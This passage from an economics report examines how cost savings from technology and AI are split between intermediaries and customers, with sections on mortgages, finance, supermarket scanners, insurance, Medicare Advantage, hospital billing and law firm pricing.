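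Hotels had the same technology, but being able to sell directly is of little use to a supplier whose customers can't find it. Many hotels are small and unknown to travelers in other countries, so they depend on online agencies such as Booking.com, which commonly charge them about 15 percent. Home sellers depend on buyers' agents in a similar way.

### Mortgages

Technology can also improve an intermediary's service without changing its price. In *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending*, Fuster, Plosser and colleagues (2019) studied American lenders that handle mortgage applications largely online. These lenders' market share rose from 2 to 8 percent between 2010 and 2016. They processed applications 20 percent faster than other lenders, after allowing for differences between loans and borrowers, and their borrowers did not default more often. These lenders also expanded more easily when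 applications surged.

*Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018) found that online mortgage lenders charged interest rates 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points higher, apparently because borrowers would pay for convenience. That is about $450 a year on a $300,000 loan. These lenders could attract customers without passing on any savings from processing.

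Borrowers may also have gained by refinancing more often. Fuster and colleagues report in the 2018 version of their paper that people in areas with more online lending were more likely to refinance their mortgages, especially when it was in their interest. Many households never get around to refinancing. For example, a family might owe $300,000 at 5 percent and be able to borrow at 4 percent from an ordinary lender, but put it off because of the paperwork. If an easy online application persuades the family to switch at 4.15 percent, it saves about $2,550 in the first year, before fees. Comparing the two lenders' rates would show only the extra $450 the family pays by borrowing online, and not the larger saving from refinancing.

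Faster processing might eventually lower prices too. In *The Time-Varying Price of Financial Intermediation in the Mortgage Market* (2017), Fuster, Lo and Willen found that lenders took a larger cut when they were busy, probably because they had little spare capacity. That surcharge should shrink if lenders can expand quickly. But the paper also found that intermediaries' cut rose between 2008 and 2014, probably because servicing and regulatory costs increased, so other factors can outweigh a saving from technology.

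### American finance as a whole

Finance has bought computers and communications equipment on an enormous scale, and one would expect its services to have become much cheaper. Philippon (2012), in *Has the U.S. Finance Industry Become Less Efficient?*, tested this with 130 years of data. The method divides what the financial industry earns, in wages and profits, by the quantity of assets it looks after:

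*unit cost = income of the financial industry / assets it intermediates*

The unit cost of financial intermediation is about 2 percent of assets a year, and it rose over the last 30 years of the data. Philippon's 2011 draft found that the unit cost was higher than a century earlier, and suggested that more trading, "whose social value is difficult to assess," had cancelled out the improvements from information technology. A version published in 2015 gives a range of 1.5 to 2 percent, and Philippon's follow-up, *The FinTech Opportunity* (2016), found only a slight decline since the financial crisis.

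As with real estate commissions, a constant percentage fee can hide a price increase. If a household's savings grow from $50,000 to $200,000 after inflation, a 2 percent fee rises from $1,000 to $4,000, although sending the statements costs no more.

The most serious objection is that a change in the mix of customers can hide a fall in costs. Suppose it costs $1 to lend $100 to a large company and $3 to lend $100 to households, which borrow in small amounts and are harder to assess. If 80 percent of lending goes to companies, the average cost is $1.40. If that share falls to 50 percent, the average rises to $2.00. A technology that cut both costs by 30 percent would bring the average back to $1.40, and the long-run figures would show no progress. Philippon adjusts for changes in borrowers' quality and reports that the adjustment is large, so the conclusion depends on getting it right.

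Other doubts concern what the industry produces. *Finance: Function Matters, Not Size* (Cochrane, 2013), a reply to related research, argues that economists understand too little about what trading achieves to say that finance is too big. This is a reason for caution in calling the extra trading waste, but weak evidence that customers got their money's worth.

An average for all of finance can also hide price falls in parts of it. Share commissions, for example, dropped to zero while the total cost of finance per dollar of assets barely moved. Because the measure adds wages and profits together, it can't distinguish an industry whose costs never fell from one whose costs fell but whose owners or staff kept the savings.

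### Scanners and supercenters

Supermarkets are intermediaries too, and the barcode scanner saved them labor on every item sold. Scanners arrived in the early 1970s, and by 1984 a tenth of American food stores had them. *Change at the Checkout* (Basker 2015) compared price changes across cities where stores installed scanners at different times and found that scanners lowered grocery prices by at least 1.4 percent in their first decade.

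If a grocer's running costs are $20 of every $100 in sales, a 1.4 percent price cut is equivalent to a 7 percent cut in those costs that shoppers receive in full. Levy (2014), in *Discussion of "Change at the Checkout"*, cites Basker's research for a consumer gain of $7.2 billion, and thinks the true figure is probably higher because shoppers also spent less time in line and got itemized receipts.

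Levy attributes the lower prices to a reduction in variable costs from scanners. A supermarket carries 25,000 to 35,000 products and changes about 15 percent of its prices each week, or roughly 4,500 prices in a store with 30,000 products. Scanners let staff change one shelf label instead of putting a new sticker on every can, provided that the state allowed it. Some states still required a price on each item, so stores there saved much less by installing scanners. In a 2013 working paper, Basker found that states with fewer restrictions of this kind accounted for a disproportionate part of the price falls.

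Competition probably spread the gain beyond the stores with scanners. Levy suggests that stores without them may have cut prices to keep their customers.

The price data cover only 15 groceries, and the people collecting them looked for the cheapest version of most products, which may not have been the same brand or quality each time. Levy also wondered whether scanners changed which prices were easy to collect. Basker's comparison with non-grocery products, which scanners should not have affected in the same way, makes it less likely that general inflation explains the result, but it can't correct for changes in quality.

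Walmart later put far more pressure on grocery prices than scanners had. *Consumer benefits from increased competition in shopping outlets* (Hausman and Leibtag, 2007) reports that Walmart's supercenters (very large stores that sell both food and general merchandise) charged about 15 to 25 percent less than traditional supermarkets for many identical foods. An earlier version of the paper concludes that low-income households benefited most. Information technology can explain only part of the price gap, because Walmart also had scale, bargaining power over suppliers and low labor costs.

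Shoppers had to switch stores to get the low prices. *The Competitive Effects of Entry* followed weekly sales at established supermarkets for 11 years. A supermarket lost 16 percent of its revenue when a supercenter opened within a mile, but it didn't cut its prices in response. Supermarkets near a Walmart tend to be cheaper than others, but this isn't evidence of a competitive effect, because their prices did not change when the Walmart arrived. In this case, shoppers gained because a cheaper firm entered, with little or no pass-through at existing firms.

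Some of the same households may have lost income as workers. Wiltshire (2022), in *Walmart Supercenters and Monopsony Power*, compared counties where a supercenter opened with counties where local opponents blocked one. Employment and earnings fell where the stores opened, and Wiltshire concludes that Walmart gradually gained power over local wages. Lehner, Parolin and colleagues (2026), in *Power and poverty*, link a supercenter opening to a 2.2 percentage point rise in poverty, or 1.6 points after allowing for changes in who lives with whom. The rise was largest among younger and less-educated adults. A price index would reflect Walmart's lower prices, which clearly benefited shoppers with jobs elsewhere, but not these losses to workers.

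### The 2 percent that innovators keep

People who expect AI's gains to reach the public sometimes cite the economist William Nordhaus. His *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) estimated that producers captured only about 2.2 percent of the social value of innovation in American business between 1948 and 2001, and that nearly all the rest went to consumers. Producers kept about 7 percent of the gain at first, but their extra profit then shrank by about 20 percent a year as others caught up.

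This is good evidence that competition eventually spreads most of the gains from new technology, but we can't use it to predict what one intermediary will do with a $6 saving. Suppose there are 100 innovations of equal value, and producers keep 1 percent of the gain from 99 of them and all of the gain from the hundredth. Producers then keep an average of 1.99 percent, even though the hundredth producer's customers get none of the gain.

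Nordhaus's method measures the total profits of business, so rivals' losses would also cancel out part of an early adopter's gain from AI in that total.

The length of the period also matters. A firm that keeps an entire saving for one year and passes it on for the next 49 has kept 2 percent of it, if all years count equally. Nordhaus's result is therefore consistent with customers getting no price cut from the saving in 2027. His calculation also can't measure savings wasted on the overheads of unnecessary firms, because if the economy produces no more than before, the statistics contain no gain to divide.

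### What separates the episodes

| Episode | Cost that fell | Price | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term life insurance | Customers' cost of comparing | Fell 8–15 percent because of Internet use | Buyers, largely at insurers' expense |
| Share trading | Handling an order | Commission fell to zero, with some costs in less visible places | Most small investors |
| Air tickets | Airlines' cost of selling directly | Airlines' commission to agents fell from 10 percent to zero | Airlines first, then travelers if fares fell |
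| Mortgages | Processing an application | Online lenders charged slightly more | Borrowers who valued speed or refinanced |
| American finance | Handling information | Stayed near 2 percent of assets | Unclear |
| Barcode scanners | Labor on each item sold | Fell at least 1.4 percent | Shoppers |

Prices fell most clearly where customers could compare equivalent products. They could do this with term life insurance but not with whole life, although the same companies sold both. Scanners and electronic trading also helped because they lowered marginal cost and every competitor could buy them. Airlines had a different advantage, since passengers already knew them and could buy from them directly.

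Where one of these conditions was missing, the technology still worked, but its benefit did not take the form of lower prices. Borrowers got mortgages faster. Brokers moved some of their charges to places where customers don't look. In finance generally, people could do more with information as it became cheaper, but nobody has shown how much the extra activity was worth.

### How AI differs

The comparison websites of 1996 could compare only products that fit on a price list. An AI agent can read a whole life insurance policy or a law firm's engagement letter and explain how it differs from another, so it could bring price competition to services where earlier technology did not. Customers may not trust the comparison, particularly if the company that supplies the agent also takes money from the sellers.

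AI can also lower several parties' costs at once. Websites helped life insurance customers but changed little at the insurers, and scanners helped grocers but didn't make it easier for shoppers to compare stores. AI, by contrast, may make it easier for a manufacturer to hire trucks directly while also making it cheaper for its broker to arrange them. The broker would then save money while facing a threat to its business, as travel agents did.

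Scanners spread slowly because a store had to pay a large sum before it saved anything. Supermarkets would accept a payback period of two to three years at most, according to Levy, and they also worried that the equipment would soon be obsolete. Firms can rent AI by the month or by the task, so small competitors can start early and the saving can spread across the industry sooner. But a firm that rents AI pays the provider for as long as it uses the system, whereas a grocer that had paid for its scanners kept the whole labor saving from then on, apart from maintenance.

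Rules that protect old procedures may matter even more for AI than they did for scanners. If the law requires a licensed person to check every document, the customer may still pay for an hour of checking even when AI writes the draft in seconds. Such a rule can be well worth having when mistakes would do serious harm, but that justification was weak for rules requiring price stickers.

Sellers can also use AI to set prices. Lowering the cost of changing prices doesn't necessarily hurt customers. Rady School of Management's *New research debunks fears of supermarket surge pricing with electronic shelf labels* (2025) describes a study of more than 180 million observations that found no sudden price rises after stores installed digital labels. But those labels show everyone in the store the same price, while Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) warns of shoppers paying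 different prices for the same groceries.

AI also makes text much cheaper to produce, which may have the same effect that cheaper trading had in finance. If an insurer uses AI to dispute more claims and customers use it to file more appeals, the two sides together may spend as much on disputes as they did before, even though each letter costs almost nothing.

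## Insurance: lower running costs, premiums and commissions

Claims take up most of an insurance premium, so an insurer that uses AI to cut its office costs can lower its prices only a little. The clearest figures are for American property and casualty insurers, which cover homes, cars and businesses but not lives or health. *US P&C Underwriting Income Surges to $60.9 Billion in 2025* gives their 2025 results from AM Best, an insurance credit rating agency. Out of every $100 in premiums, about $67 went to claims and about $26 to running costs, including agents' commissions. That left about $7 in profit, not counting what insurers earn by investing premiums until claims fall due.

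Suppose the $26 consists of $11 in commission, $3 in taxes and fees, and $12 in the insurer's own costs, such as staff, software and advertising. If AI cut the $12 by 40 percent, the premium could fall by about $4.80 without anyone else receiving less. AI might also reduce the $67, by catching fraud or processing claims with fewer people. American insurers report the cost of handling claims together with the claims, so a saving on claims staff lowers the loss ratio and leaves the expense ratio unchanged.

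### Expense ratios since 2014

These insurers' expense ratio fell from 27.7 percent in 2014 to 25.3 percent in 2024, according to AM Best figures in Carrier Management (2026). AM Best's *Best's Special Report* of January 2026 attributes 1.9 points of the fall to "other acquisition expenses", the costs of winning business apart from commission, and 0.5 points to general expenses. AM Best credits digital systems and automation, but also remote work, because insurers now spend a smaller share of premiums on rent.

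The expense ratio can fall even if nothing has become cheaper. An insurer that charges $1,000 for a policy and spends $277 on running costs has an expense ratio of 27.7 percent. If car repairs become more expensive and the premium rises to $1,095, the same $277 gives a ratio of 25.3 percent. Running costs have grown a good deal in dollar terms. A 2022 AM Best report found that they had risen roughly in step with premiums over the previous decade. The lower ratio in 2024 means that running costs had grown more slowly than premiums.

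We also can't tell from these figures whether customers received the 2.4 points, because claims vary so much. The share of premiums that went to claims fell by 5.4 points in 2024 alone, and a change of that size would make any effect of cheaper administration on prices very hard to see.

Insurers spend some of their savings competing with each other for customers. When car and home insurance became profitable again in 2024, the industry's advertising expenses rose by 60 percent. The 20 largest car insurers had spent almost $7.4 billion on advertising in 2022, even after cutting back. Much of this spending probably just moves customers from one insurer to another.

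### Why commissions have held up

Commissions barely changed as a share of premiums between 2014 and 2024. They vary by type of insurance, from 6–8 percent for car insurance to over 16 percent for package policies sold to small and medium-sized businesses. As with real estate agents, a steady percentage means a larger dollar commission per sale when the price rises.

Agents and brokers may have captured some of the savings from insurers' lower running costs. *Best's Special Report*, published by AM Best in January 2024, shows that insurers' expense ratio, which includes commissions, fell by 2.6 points over a decade even though agents and brokers received an extra 1 percent of premiums. If we ignore a small difference in how AM Best measures premiums for the two figures, insurers cut their other expenses by about $3.60 for every $100 of premium and paid $1 of that to agents and brokers. The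 increase in commissions came from business insurance, since commissions on personal policies stayed roughly flat.

The consultancy McKinsey found in *How AI will reshape the economics of insurance* that commissions have hardly changed since 2005. Comparison websites made term life insurance cheaper in the 1990s, but intermediaries such as agents and brokers still sell about 85 percent of American property and casualty insurance. McKinsey also found that established insurers selling through several channels have cost ratios at least 30 percent higher than insurers that sell only directly, almost entirely because of sales and distribution. For example, if a direct seller spends 21 percent of premiums on running costs, an insurer selling through several channels spends at least 27 percent. Customers who don't need an agent's advice could therefore save more by buying directly than most forecasts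 expect from AI in the back office.

AI could make insurance agents less necessary. According to McKinsey, nearly half of North American customers already use AI when buying personal insurance. McKinsey expects AI assistants to come between customers and insurers first in simple products such as car insurance. For complicated business policies, it describes a scenario in which agents remain but earn lower commissions, and some of the difference initially goes to insurers rather than customers.

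### Morgan Stanley's forecast

In January 2026 the investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated how AI would affect insurers' profits, according to Carrier Management. Its analysts took each company's mix of jobs, estimated the share of tasks in each job that AI agents could do, and multiplied that share by salaries. For example, an insurance sales agent in the United States earns about $82,000 a year, so if AI can do 21 percent of the work, the potential saving is about $17,000 a year.

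The analysts expect savings to arrive slowly. They put the potential saving in 2026 at over $6 billion across the insurers they follow, but they assume that only about $600 million of it reaches profit that year and that introducing the AI costs $3 billion. Profit would therefore be about $2.4 billion lower than without AI. By 2030, they expect the introduction costs to be largely over and the whole saving to reach profit.

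| Insurers in 2030 | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expense ratio | 30.5% | 28.5% |
| Operating profit | $82.7 billion | $92.1 billion |
| Operating margin, as a share of revenue | 15.6% | 17.4% |

Dividing profit by margin gives revenue of about $530 billion in both columns, so the forecast includes no fall in premiums. Profit rises by the same $9.3 billion that AI saves, apart from rounding, which leaves none of the savings for customers, agents or remaining staff. The forecast assumes this result, so it isn't evidence that insurers will keep their savings. Morgan Stanley does expect AI to affect pricing, but in a later stage of adoption that most of the report doesn't cover.

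Insurers gain much less if they pass the savings on through lower premiums. If half of the $9.3 billion went to customers, profit would rise by about $4.7 billion and the margin by about one percentage point instead of 1.8. If customers received all of it, profit wouldn't rise, but the margin would still go up by about 0.3 points because revenue would be smaller. Customers would hardly notice either way, because two points off the expense ratio is worth at most about $40 a year to a household that pays $2,000 for car insurance.

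Morgan Stanley forecasts that insurance brokers' margins will rise by 3.5 percentage points, almost twice the gain for insurers. Brokers' margins rise more because staff make up a larger share of their costs and their revenue doesn't include the money that pays claims. But the broker gains less in dollars. On a $100 premium with an $11 commission, the broker gains about 39 cents, which is 3.5 percent of the commission, while the insurer saves nearly $2. The broker's gain also depends on commissions staying where they are.

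Competition in 2026 makes it less likely that insurers will keep all the gains from AI. Anthony Molinaro of AM Best expects falling prices in several kinds of business insurance to raise claims and running costs by a couple of percentage points as a share of premiums, and he expects margins in personal insurance to shrink. One ordinary year of weaker prices can therefore cost insurers as much as Morgan Stanley expects them to gain from AI by 2030. Such periods, which insurers call soft markets, occurred long before AI, so lower premiums in 2026 don't show that insurers are passing on AI savings.

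Mutual insurers, such as the large American home and car insurer State Farm, add to the pressure because their policyholders own them. A mutual that saves money through AI has no shareholders to pay, so it can lower premiums or pay policyholders a dividend. Rivals that keep their own savings then risk losing customers. But a mutual can also add the money to its reserves or spend it on staff, and its rivals lose little if most customers never compare prices.

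### Do the savings show up at all?

Past productivity gains have not made insurers cheaper to run. McKinsey estimates that technology has raised labor productivity since 2005 by 14 percent in property and casualty insurance and 24 percent in life insurance. Over the same period, insurers' operating costs rose as a share of revenue, while those of airlines, carmakers and telephone companies fell. McKinsey's text gives the global rise as 10 percent, but its chart shows 17 percent globally and 60 percent in North America.

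The North American figure seems to contradict AM Best's falling expense ratio. Both could be right, because McKinsey studied large companies, included life and health insurers, and used a broader measure of overheads. Still, such a large discrepancy is a reason not to rely heavily on either figure.

McKinsey argues that rising technology bills, regulatory compliance costs, and new software layered on old systems used up the gains. If so, much of what insurers saved on clerks went to software companies and to the staff who kept the old and new systems working together. Shareholders don't appear to have kept the savings, since insurers' profits grew about 4.3 percent a year while premiums grew 4.9 percent.

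AI may cut insurers' costs more than earlier software did because it can take over more of the work. McKinsey, which sells advice on such projects, reports that some insurers have already cut the cost of signing up a customer by 20 to 40 percent. Savings on that one task don't necessarily lower an insurer's total costs.

The industry's accounts show no saving so far. In 2025 running costs rose by 7.1 percent while written premiums rose by 4.7 percent, so the expense ratio went up by about half a percentage point. This is consistent with Morgan Stanley's expectation that insurers will pay for AI before they benefit from it, but also with a continuation of the pattern of the last 20 years.

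UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, expects AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill*. The company takes in more than $400 billion a year, so the saving is about a quarter of 1 percent of revenue. Even if UnitedHealth passed the whole saving on to customers, a $10,000 premium would fall by only about $25.

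### What happened when Medicare paid insurers more

The best evidence on how insurers divide a gain comes from Medicare, the American government's health insurance for older people. Members can choose a private plan, known as Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a fixed monthly amount for each member, and the insurer may charge the member a premium on top. A $1 increase in the government's payment affects the insurer much as a $1 fall in the cost of covering that member would.

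Cabral, Geruso and Mahoney (2018), in *Do Larger Health Insurance Subsidies Benefit Patients or Producers?*, studied an increase of this kind. In 2001 a new law set a minimum payment of $525 a month in urban counties and $475 in rural ones. Insurers in an urban county where the payment had been $450 got $75 more, while those in counties already above the minimum got nothing extra. The average increase was about $50 a month, or 12 percent. Cabral and colleagues compared premiums and benefits in the two groups of counties before and after the change. Premiums had been following similar trends in both groups, so the later difference probably came from the payments.

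By the third year, premiums had fallen by 45 cents for each extra dollar and benefits had improved by another 9 cents, so members received 54 cents in total. According to the economists' summary in Microeconomic Insights, members didn't rate their plans more highly after accounting for these improvements, so hidden gains in quality are unlikely to account for the other 46 cents.

If a lower premium attracts sicker people, the insurer's average cost rises, so even a perfectly competitive insurer can't pass on the full dollar. Cabral and colleagues estimate that this explains 15 cents of the 46-cent shortfall. They attribute the other 31 cents to weak competition, and differences between counties support that explanation. Premiums fell by 74 cents per dollar in the most competitive third of markets, compared with 13 cents in the least competitive third.

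The 13 cents passed on is well below the 50 cents of each dollar that even a monopolist facing linear demand would pass on. Simple models of competition can evidently overstate how well customers do in a concentrated insurance market.

A comparison of metropolitan areas just above and just below 250,000 people produced an even lower estimate. The higher urban minimum applied only to areas with at least that many people, so insurers there received more for covering similar people. Duggan, Starc and Vabson (2016), in *Who benefits when the government pays more?*, found that only about one-eighth of the extra money reached members, as better coverage. (The estimate in their 2014 draft was one-fifth.) A somewhat larger share became profit. More insurers entered the areas with higher payments, and there were signs of a large increase in advertising. Extra money had a similar effect in real estate,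 where it attracted more agents and led to more selling effort.

Customers would get $3.24 of a $6 saving under one estimate and 75 cents under the other. The estimates come from different years and different sets of counties, and nobody has fully reconciled them. A later paper, *Association Between the Medicare Advantage Quartile Adjustment System and Plan Behavior*, uses data from 2017 to 2021 and finds that higher payments lowered premiums but left most benefits and the number of plans unchanged.

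Doctors and clinics can lose when insurers gain. In *Long-Term Echoes of Short-Term Policy*, a 2024 draft, Buchmueller, Kaye and colleagues found that plans paid less for outpatient care in areas where the government paid the plans more, probably because these plans had attracted more members and could bargain harder. The effect lasted after the government had largely phased out the higher payments.

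Every insurer in a county received the higher payment at once, but AI may help some insurers much more than others, and firms usually pass on less of a saving that their rivals don't share. The government can also receive part of an AI saving. Since 2006, Medicare Advantage insurers have submitted bids based on their expected costs, and when a bid is below the benchmark, the insurer must spend part of the difference on extra benefits. If that part is 60 percent and AI saves an insurer $20 a month per member, lowering the bid by $20 gives members $12 more in benefits and the government $8. If the insurer leaves the bid alone, it keeps the $20, subject to a limit on administrative costs and profit.

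### A minimum share for medical care

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 is meant to limit how much American health insurers keep. It requires them to spend on medical claims at least 80 percent of premiums from individuals and small employers, and 85 percent of premiums from large employers. An insurer that collects $100 from individuals and spends $79 on their care has to refund $1.

The rule does little to direct AI savings to customers. Take an insurer with $100 in premiums, $80 in claims, $15 in running costs and $5 in profit. If AI cuts the running costs to $9, the insurer can keep its premiums the same, raise its profit to $11 and still comply, because the rule limits only the total of running costs and profit. Competition might make it lower its premiums anyway.

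If the insurer instead uses AI to find $1 of overpayments to hospitals, its claims fall to $79 and it must refund the dollar. Customers would benefit, but the insurer would have paid for the AI and gained nothing. An insurer close to the limit therefore has a stronger incentive to automate its own offices than to reduce spending on care.

Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2018), in *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance*, tested how insurers responded when the rule took effect in 2011. Using data from 2005 to 2013, they compared insurers that had usually spent too little on claims with insurers that already met the standard. An insurer could comply by lowering premiums or by letting claims rise. Premiums hardly changed, while claims rose by about 7 percent in the individual market and by an imprecisely estimated 2 percent in the employer market.

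Insurers gave customers some of the money back, refunding over $1 billion for 2011 and nearly $2.8 billion in total by the end of 2015. Customers may also have gained from the higher claims, if these reflect more generous coverage. In the American Economic Association's *Capping health insurers' profit margins* (2019), Marone says some of the increase probably lowered what patients paid out of pocket. But if insurers simply paid hospitals higher prices, patients gained nothing. The study can't separate the two. Because it compares insurers with one another, it also can't show whether the rule held down premiums across the whole market.

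Insurers also tried to reclassify some administrative costs, such as nurse hotlines, as spending to improve the quality of care, which counts toward the 80 percent. AI systems that advise patients would be obvious candidates for the same reclassification.

### Choosing safer customers

An insurer can use AI to predict more accurately who will make a claim. McKinsey considers this one of AI's main attractions, because an insurer that understands a risk better can price it more competitively. Better prediction looks like a cost saving to the insurer, but across the public as a whole it may only change who pays for claims.

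Suppose two car insurers with no running costs each cover 100 drivers. Half of each insurer's drivers cost $600 a year in claims and half cost $1,400, but neither insurer can tell them apart, so both charge everyone $1,000. One insurer then buys an AI system that identifies the safer drivers, and offers them $900 policies. It attracts all 100 safer drivers, while the riskier ones end up with its rival at $1,000.

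The insurer with AI now collects $90,000 and pays $60,000 in claims, so it earns $30,000. The safer drivers save $10,000 in total. The rival collects $100,000 and pays $140,000, so it loses $40,000, which equals the first insurer's profit plus the drivers' savings. The first insurer's loss ratio has fallen from 100 percent to 67 percent, but total claims are still $200,000 because no accidents were prevented.

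The rival can't keep losing money, so it raises its price to $1,400 or buys the same AI. Competition then brings the safer drivers' price down to $600. The average premium is still $1,000, plus whatever the AI costs. Safer drivers pay $400 less than at the start and riskier drivers pay $400 more. Some people will find that fair, especially where drivers can control their risk. The price difference is harder to defend when the AI has detected an illness or a dangerous neighborhood.

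Better prediction creates value if it changes behavior or brings in people who had no insurance. A device that warns drivers when they brake too late may prevent accidents. McKinsey also points to extreme weather damage to homes and cyberattacks on businesses, where insurers charge high premiums or refuse cover because they can't estimate the risk. If AI lets them offer cover at a reasonable price, customers gain even though claims don't get cheaper.

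The law limits this kind of sorting in some markets. Since 2014, US law has almost entirely banned health insurers from basing individual premiums on a person's health, although insurers can still try to design plans that appeal to healthier people.

### Hospitals' AI against insurers' AI

American hospitals often earn more when a patient's record lists more diagnoses, because these place the case in a higher-paying category. AI can search records for conditions that staff didn't list, or listen to a consultation and write fuller notes. Insurers use AI to check the resulting bills.

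On September 24, 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, whose 31 member companies insure over 100 million people, published an estimate of what hospitals' use of AI was costing those companies. *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026) reports that more complex billing for hospital stays added $942 million to the insurers' costs in 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Of that amount, $653 million was for secondary conditions, which are illnesses other than the one that brought the patient to the hospital. Among patients having major bowel surgery, recorded cases of partial blockage rose by 55 percent in under three years, and recorded cases of excess acid in the body rose by 33 percent.

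The Association mainly argues that treatment did not change along with the diagnoses. Hospitals recorded more anemia, for example, but gave no more blood transfusions, a common treatment for it. An earlier Blue Cross analysis of new mothers found the same pattern. According to Fortune (2026), one anemia diagnosis rose from 4 percent to 12.3 percent of maternity admissions at some hospitals between 2022 and 2025, with little change in transfusions. At the hospital system with the steepest rise, an audit found that fewer than 20 percent of the cases met the medical criteria.

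The evidence that billing changed is stronger than the evidence that AI changed it. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) quotes the Association as saying that a sharp increase in complex diagnoses "appears to have added" $942 million, though headlines described that amount as the cost of AI. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* explains that the Association's earlier research linked the trend to AI through technology companies' announcements and surveys of hospitals. Comparing the same hospitals before and after they installed AI would be much more convincing. Razia Hashmi, a vice president of the Association, concedes in Muoio (2026), *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, that there "may be an element of correct coding", though she thinks inflated billing is more likely.

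Hospitals reject the accusation. The American Hospital Association replied that the September analysis "lacks the context needed to meaningfully assess" the tools' effect on quality, access or spending. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026), from shortly before, says that AI makes billing more accurate and that critics ignore other causes, such as an aging population. Aging is too slow to explain a 55 percent rise in one diagnosis within three years, but more accurate records could explain it if hospitals used to miss conditions that patients had. The companies that make billing tools blame the billing system rather than AI, according to LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs* (2026).

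Even if every new diagnosis is correct, insurers are paying more for the same care. The extra money goes first to hospitals and their AI providers. Customers later pay for it through premiums, unless insurers negotiate lower basic rates. Spread over everyone these companies cover, $942 million is less than $5 a person a year. The effect outside hospital wards may be larger. HFMA (2026), the publication of an association of healthcare finance managers, reports a Blue Cross estimate of at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care over three years.

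Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026) reports that the accounting firm PwC expects employers' medical costs to rise by 9 percent in 2027 and names AI documentation by hospitals and doctors as one of the largest causes. That increase comes to hundreds of dollars a person, and the Blue Cross estimates account for only a small part of it.

Hospitals and insurers cannot easily stop using AI against each other in billing disputes. Suppose a hospital spends $1 million on billing AI and collects an extra $5 million from an insurer. The insurer then spends $1 million on AI that challenges bills and wins the $5 million back. Each is now $1 million worse off, but either would lose $5 million if it alone gave up its system. UnitedHealth projects savings of nearly $1 billion, and the hospital company HCA expects to save roughly $400 million in 2026. Both figures could be accurate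 and still overstate the gain to the public, because a company can count money won from the other side as a saving.

The minimum spending rule may even weaken insurers' resistance to higher billing. If claims rise from $80 to $88 and the premium rises from $100 to $110, the amount an insurer may keep for running costs and profit rises from $20 to $22. Insurers still have a strong reason to resist in the short run, because they set premiums in advance and must absorb unexpected claims until the next renewal. That reason largely disappears once higher billing is normal and every insurer has included it in its premiums.

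## Legal services: fewer hours, higher rates and fixed fees

A law firm is an intermediary between its clients and a legal system that most of them could hardly use alone. It knows the law and court procedures, and it finds the right lawyers for each matter. It makes money rather like a reseller, paying its junior lawyers (associates) a salary and selling their time by the hour at a much higher price. The difference covers overheads and the profits of the partners who own the firm.

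Clients find it hard to judge how much of their lawyers' time they needed. A freight customer can see whether the truck arrived, but a company that pays for 100 hours of work on a contract can't tell whether 60 would have protected it equally well. It may not find out for years whether the contract is sound. AI makes this harder, because an invoice lists the hours lawyers worked, not the hours AI saved. Law firms may not know how many hours AI saved either. 9fin, a financial news service, quotes a senior partner who asked, "How should I know how much time I didn't spend doing something?"

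### One matter under three pricing rules

Suppose a matter takes 100 hours and the firm charges $600 an hour, so the client pays $60,000. The firm spends 65 percent of that, or $39,000, on salaries and overheads, which leaves the partners $21,000. AI then cuts the work to 50 hours. If the firm employs fewer lawyers or gives them other work, its costs for this matter fall to $19,500, before AI fees.

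| Pricing rule | Client pays | Firm's costs | Partners' profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, 100 hours at $600 | $60,000 | $39,000 | $21,000 |
| 50 hours at $600 | $30,000 | $19,500 | $10,500 |
| 50 hours at $810 | $40,500 | $19,500 | $21,000 |
| 50 hours at $1,200 | $60,000 | $19,500 | $40,500 |
| Fixed fee of $60,000 | $60,000 | $19,500 | $40,500 |
| Fixed fee renegotiated to $45,000 | $45,000 | $19,500 | $25,500 |

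If the hourly rate stays at $600, the client saves $30,000 but the firm saves only $19,500, so the partners lose half their profit on the matter. If other clients are waiting, the partners may not mind, because the firm can bill those clients $30,000 for the 50 freed hours. A firm without enough other work has good reason to raise its rate or avoid AI.

At $810 an hour, the partners earn what they did before and the client receives the whole $19,500 saving. The firm can therefore raise its rate by 35 percent and still pass on the full saving. If it charges $1,200 an hour, it keeps the full saving itself.

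Under a fixed fee, the firm keeps the saving until the client renegotiates or finds a cheaper firm. This gives the firm the strongest incentive to use AI, since each hour of work it avoids adds to its profit. It also gives the firm an incentive to skip work that the client needs but can't check.

*Exploring the Impact of AI on the Economics of Big Law* (2024) predicted that, unless law firms changed their business model, hourly billing would pass AI's gains to clients as lower fees per matter. This outcome, shown in the second row of the table, depends on the hourly rate staying the same.

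### Rates and profits since 2023

Associates at the largest American firms charged an average of $798 an hour in 2026, up 33 percent since 2023, according to the legal technology company Persuit, cited in Human Resources Director's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay* (2026). That implies a 2023 rate of $600, as in the example. At $798, a matter that used to take 100 hours must now take fewer than about 75 to cost the client less. General inflation accounts for part of the rate increase.

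An average rate can also rise when no lawyer charges more. Suppose the 100 hours consist of 80 associate hours at $500 and 20 partner hours at $1,000, an average of $600. If AI removes 50 of the associate hours, the bill falls to $35,000 but the average rate rises to $700. This change in the mix of hours can't explain much of the increase in Persuit's figures, because Persuit lists associates and partners separately, and partners' rates rose 29 percent.

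At American law firms, rates rose by 7.3 percent on average in 2025 and profits by 13 percent, according to Colliander's *Kunderna vill ha AI-rabatt* (2026), which draws on the annual market study by Thomson Reuters and Georgetown Law. LawSites' *Legal tech spending surges 9.7% as firms race to integrate AI* (2026) reports from the same study that billable hours rose by 2.5 percent. About three-quarters of the growth in billings therefore came from higher rates. Lawyers shared in the gains, with pay rising by more than 8 percent, according to Thomson Reuters' *Legal Industry Experiencing Tectonic Shift* (2026). Law360's *Firm Revenue Climbs 12.4% In First Half Of 2026* (2026) attributes the continued growth to record rate gains, strong demand and higher productivity.

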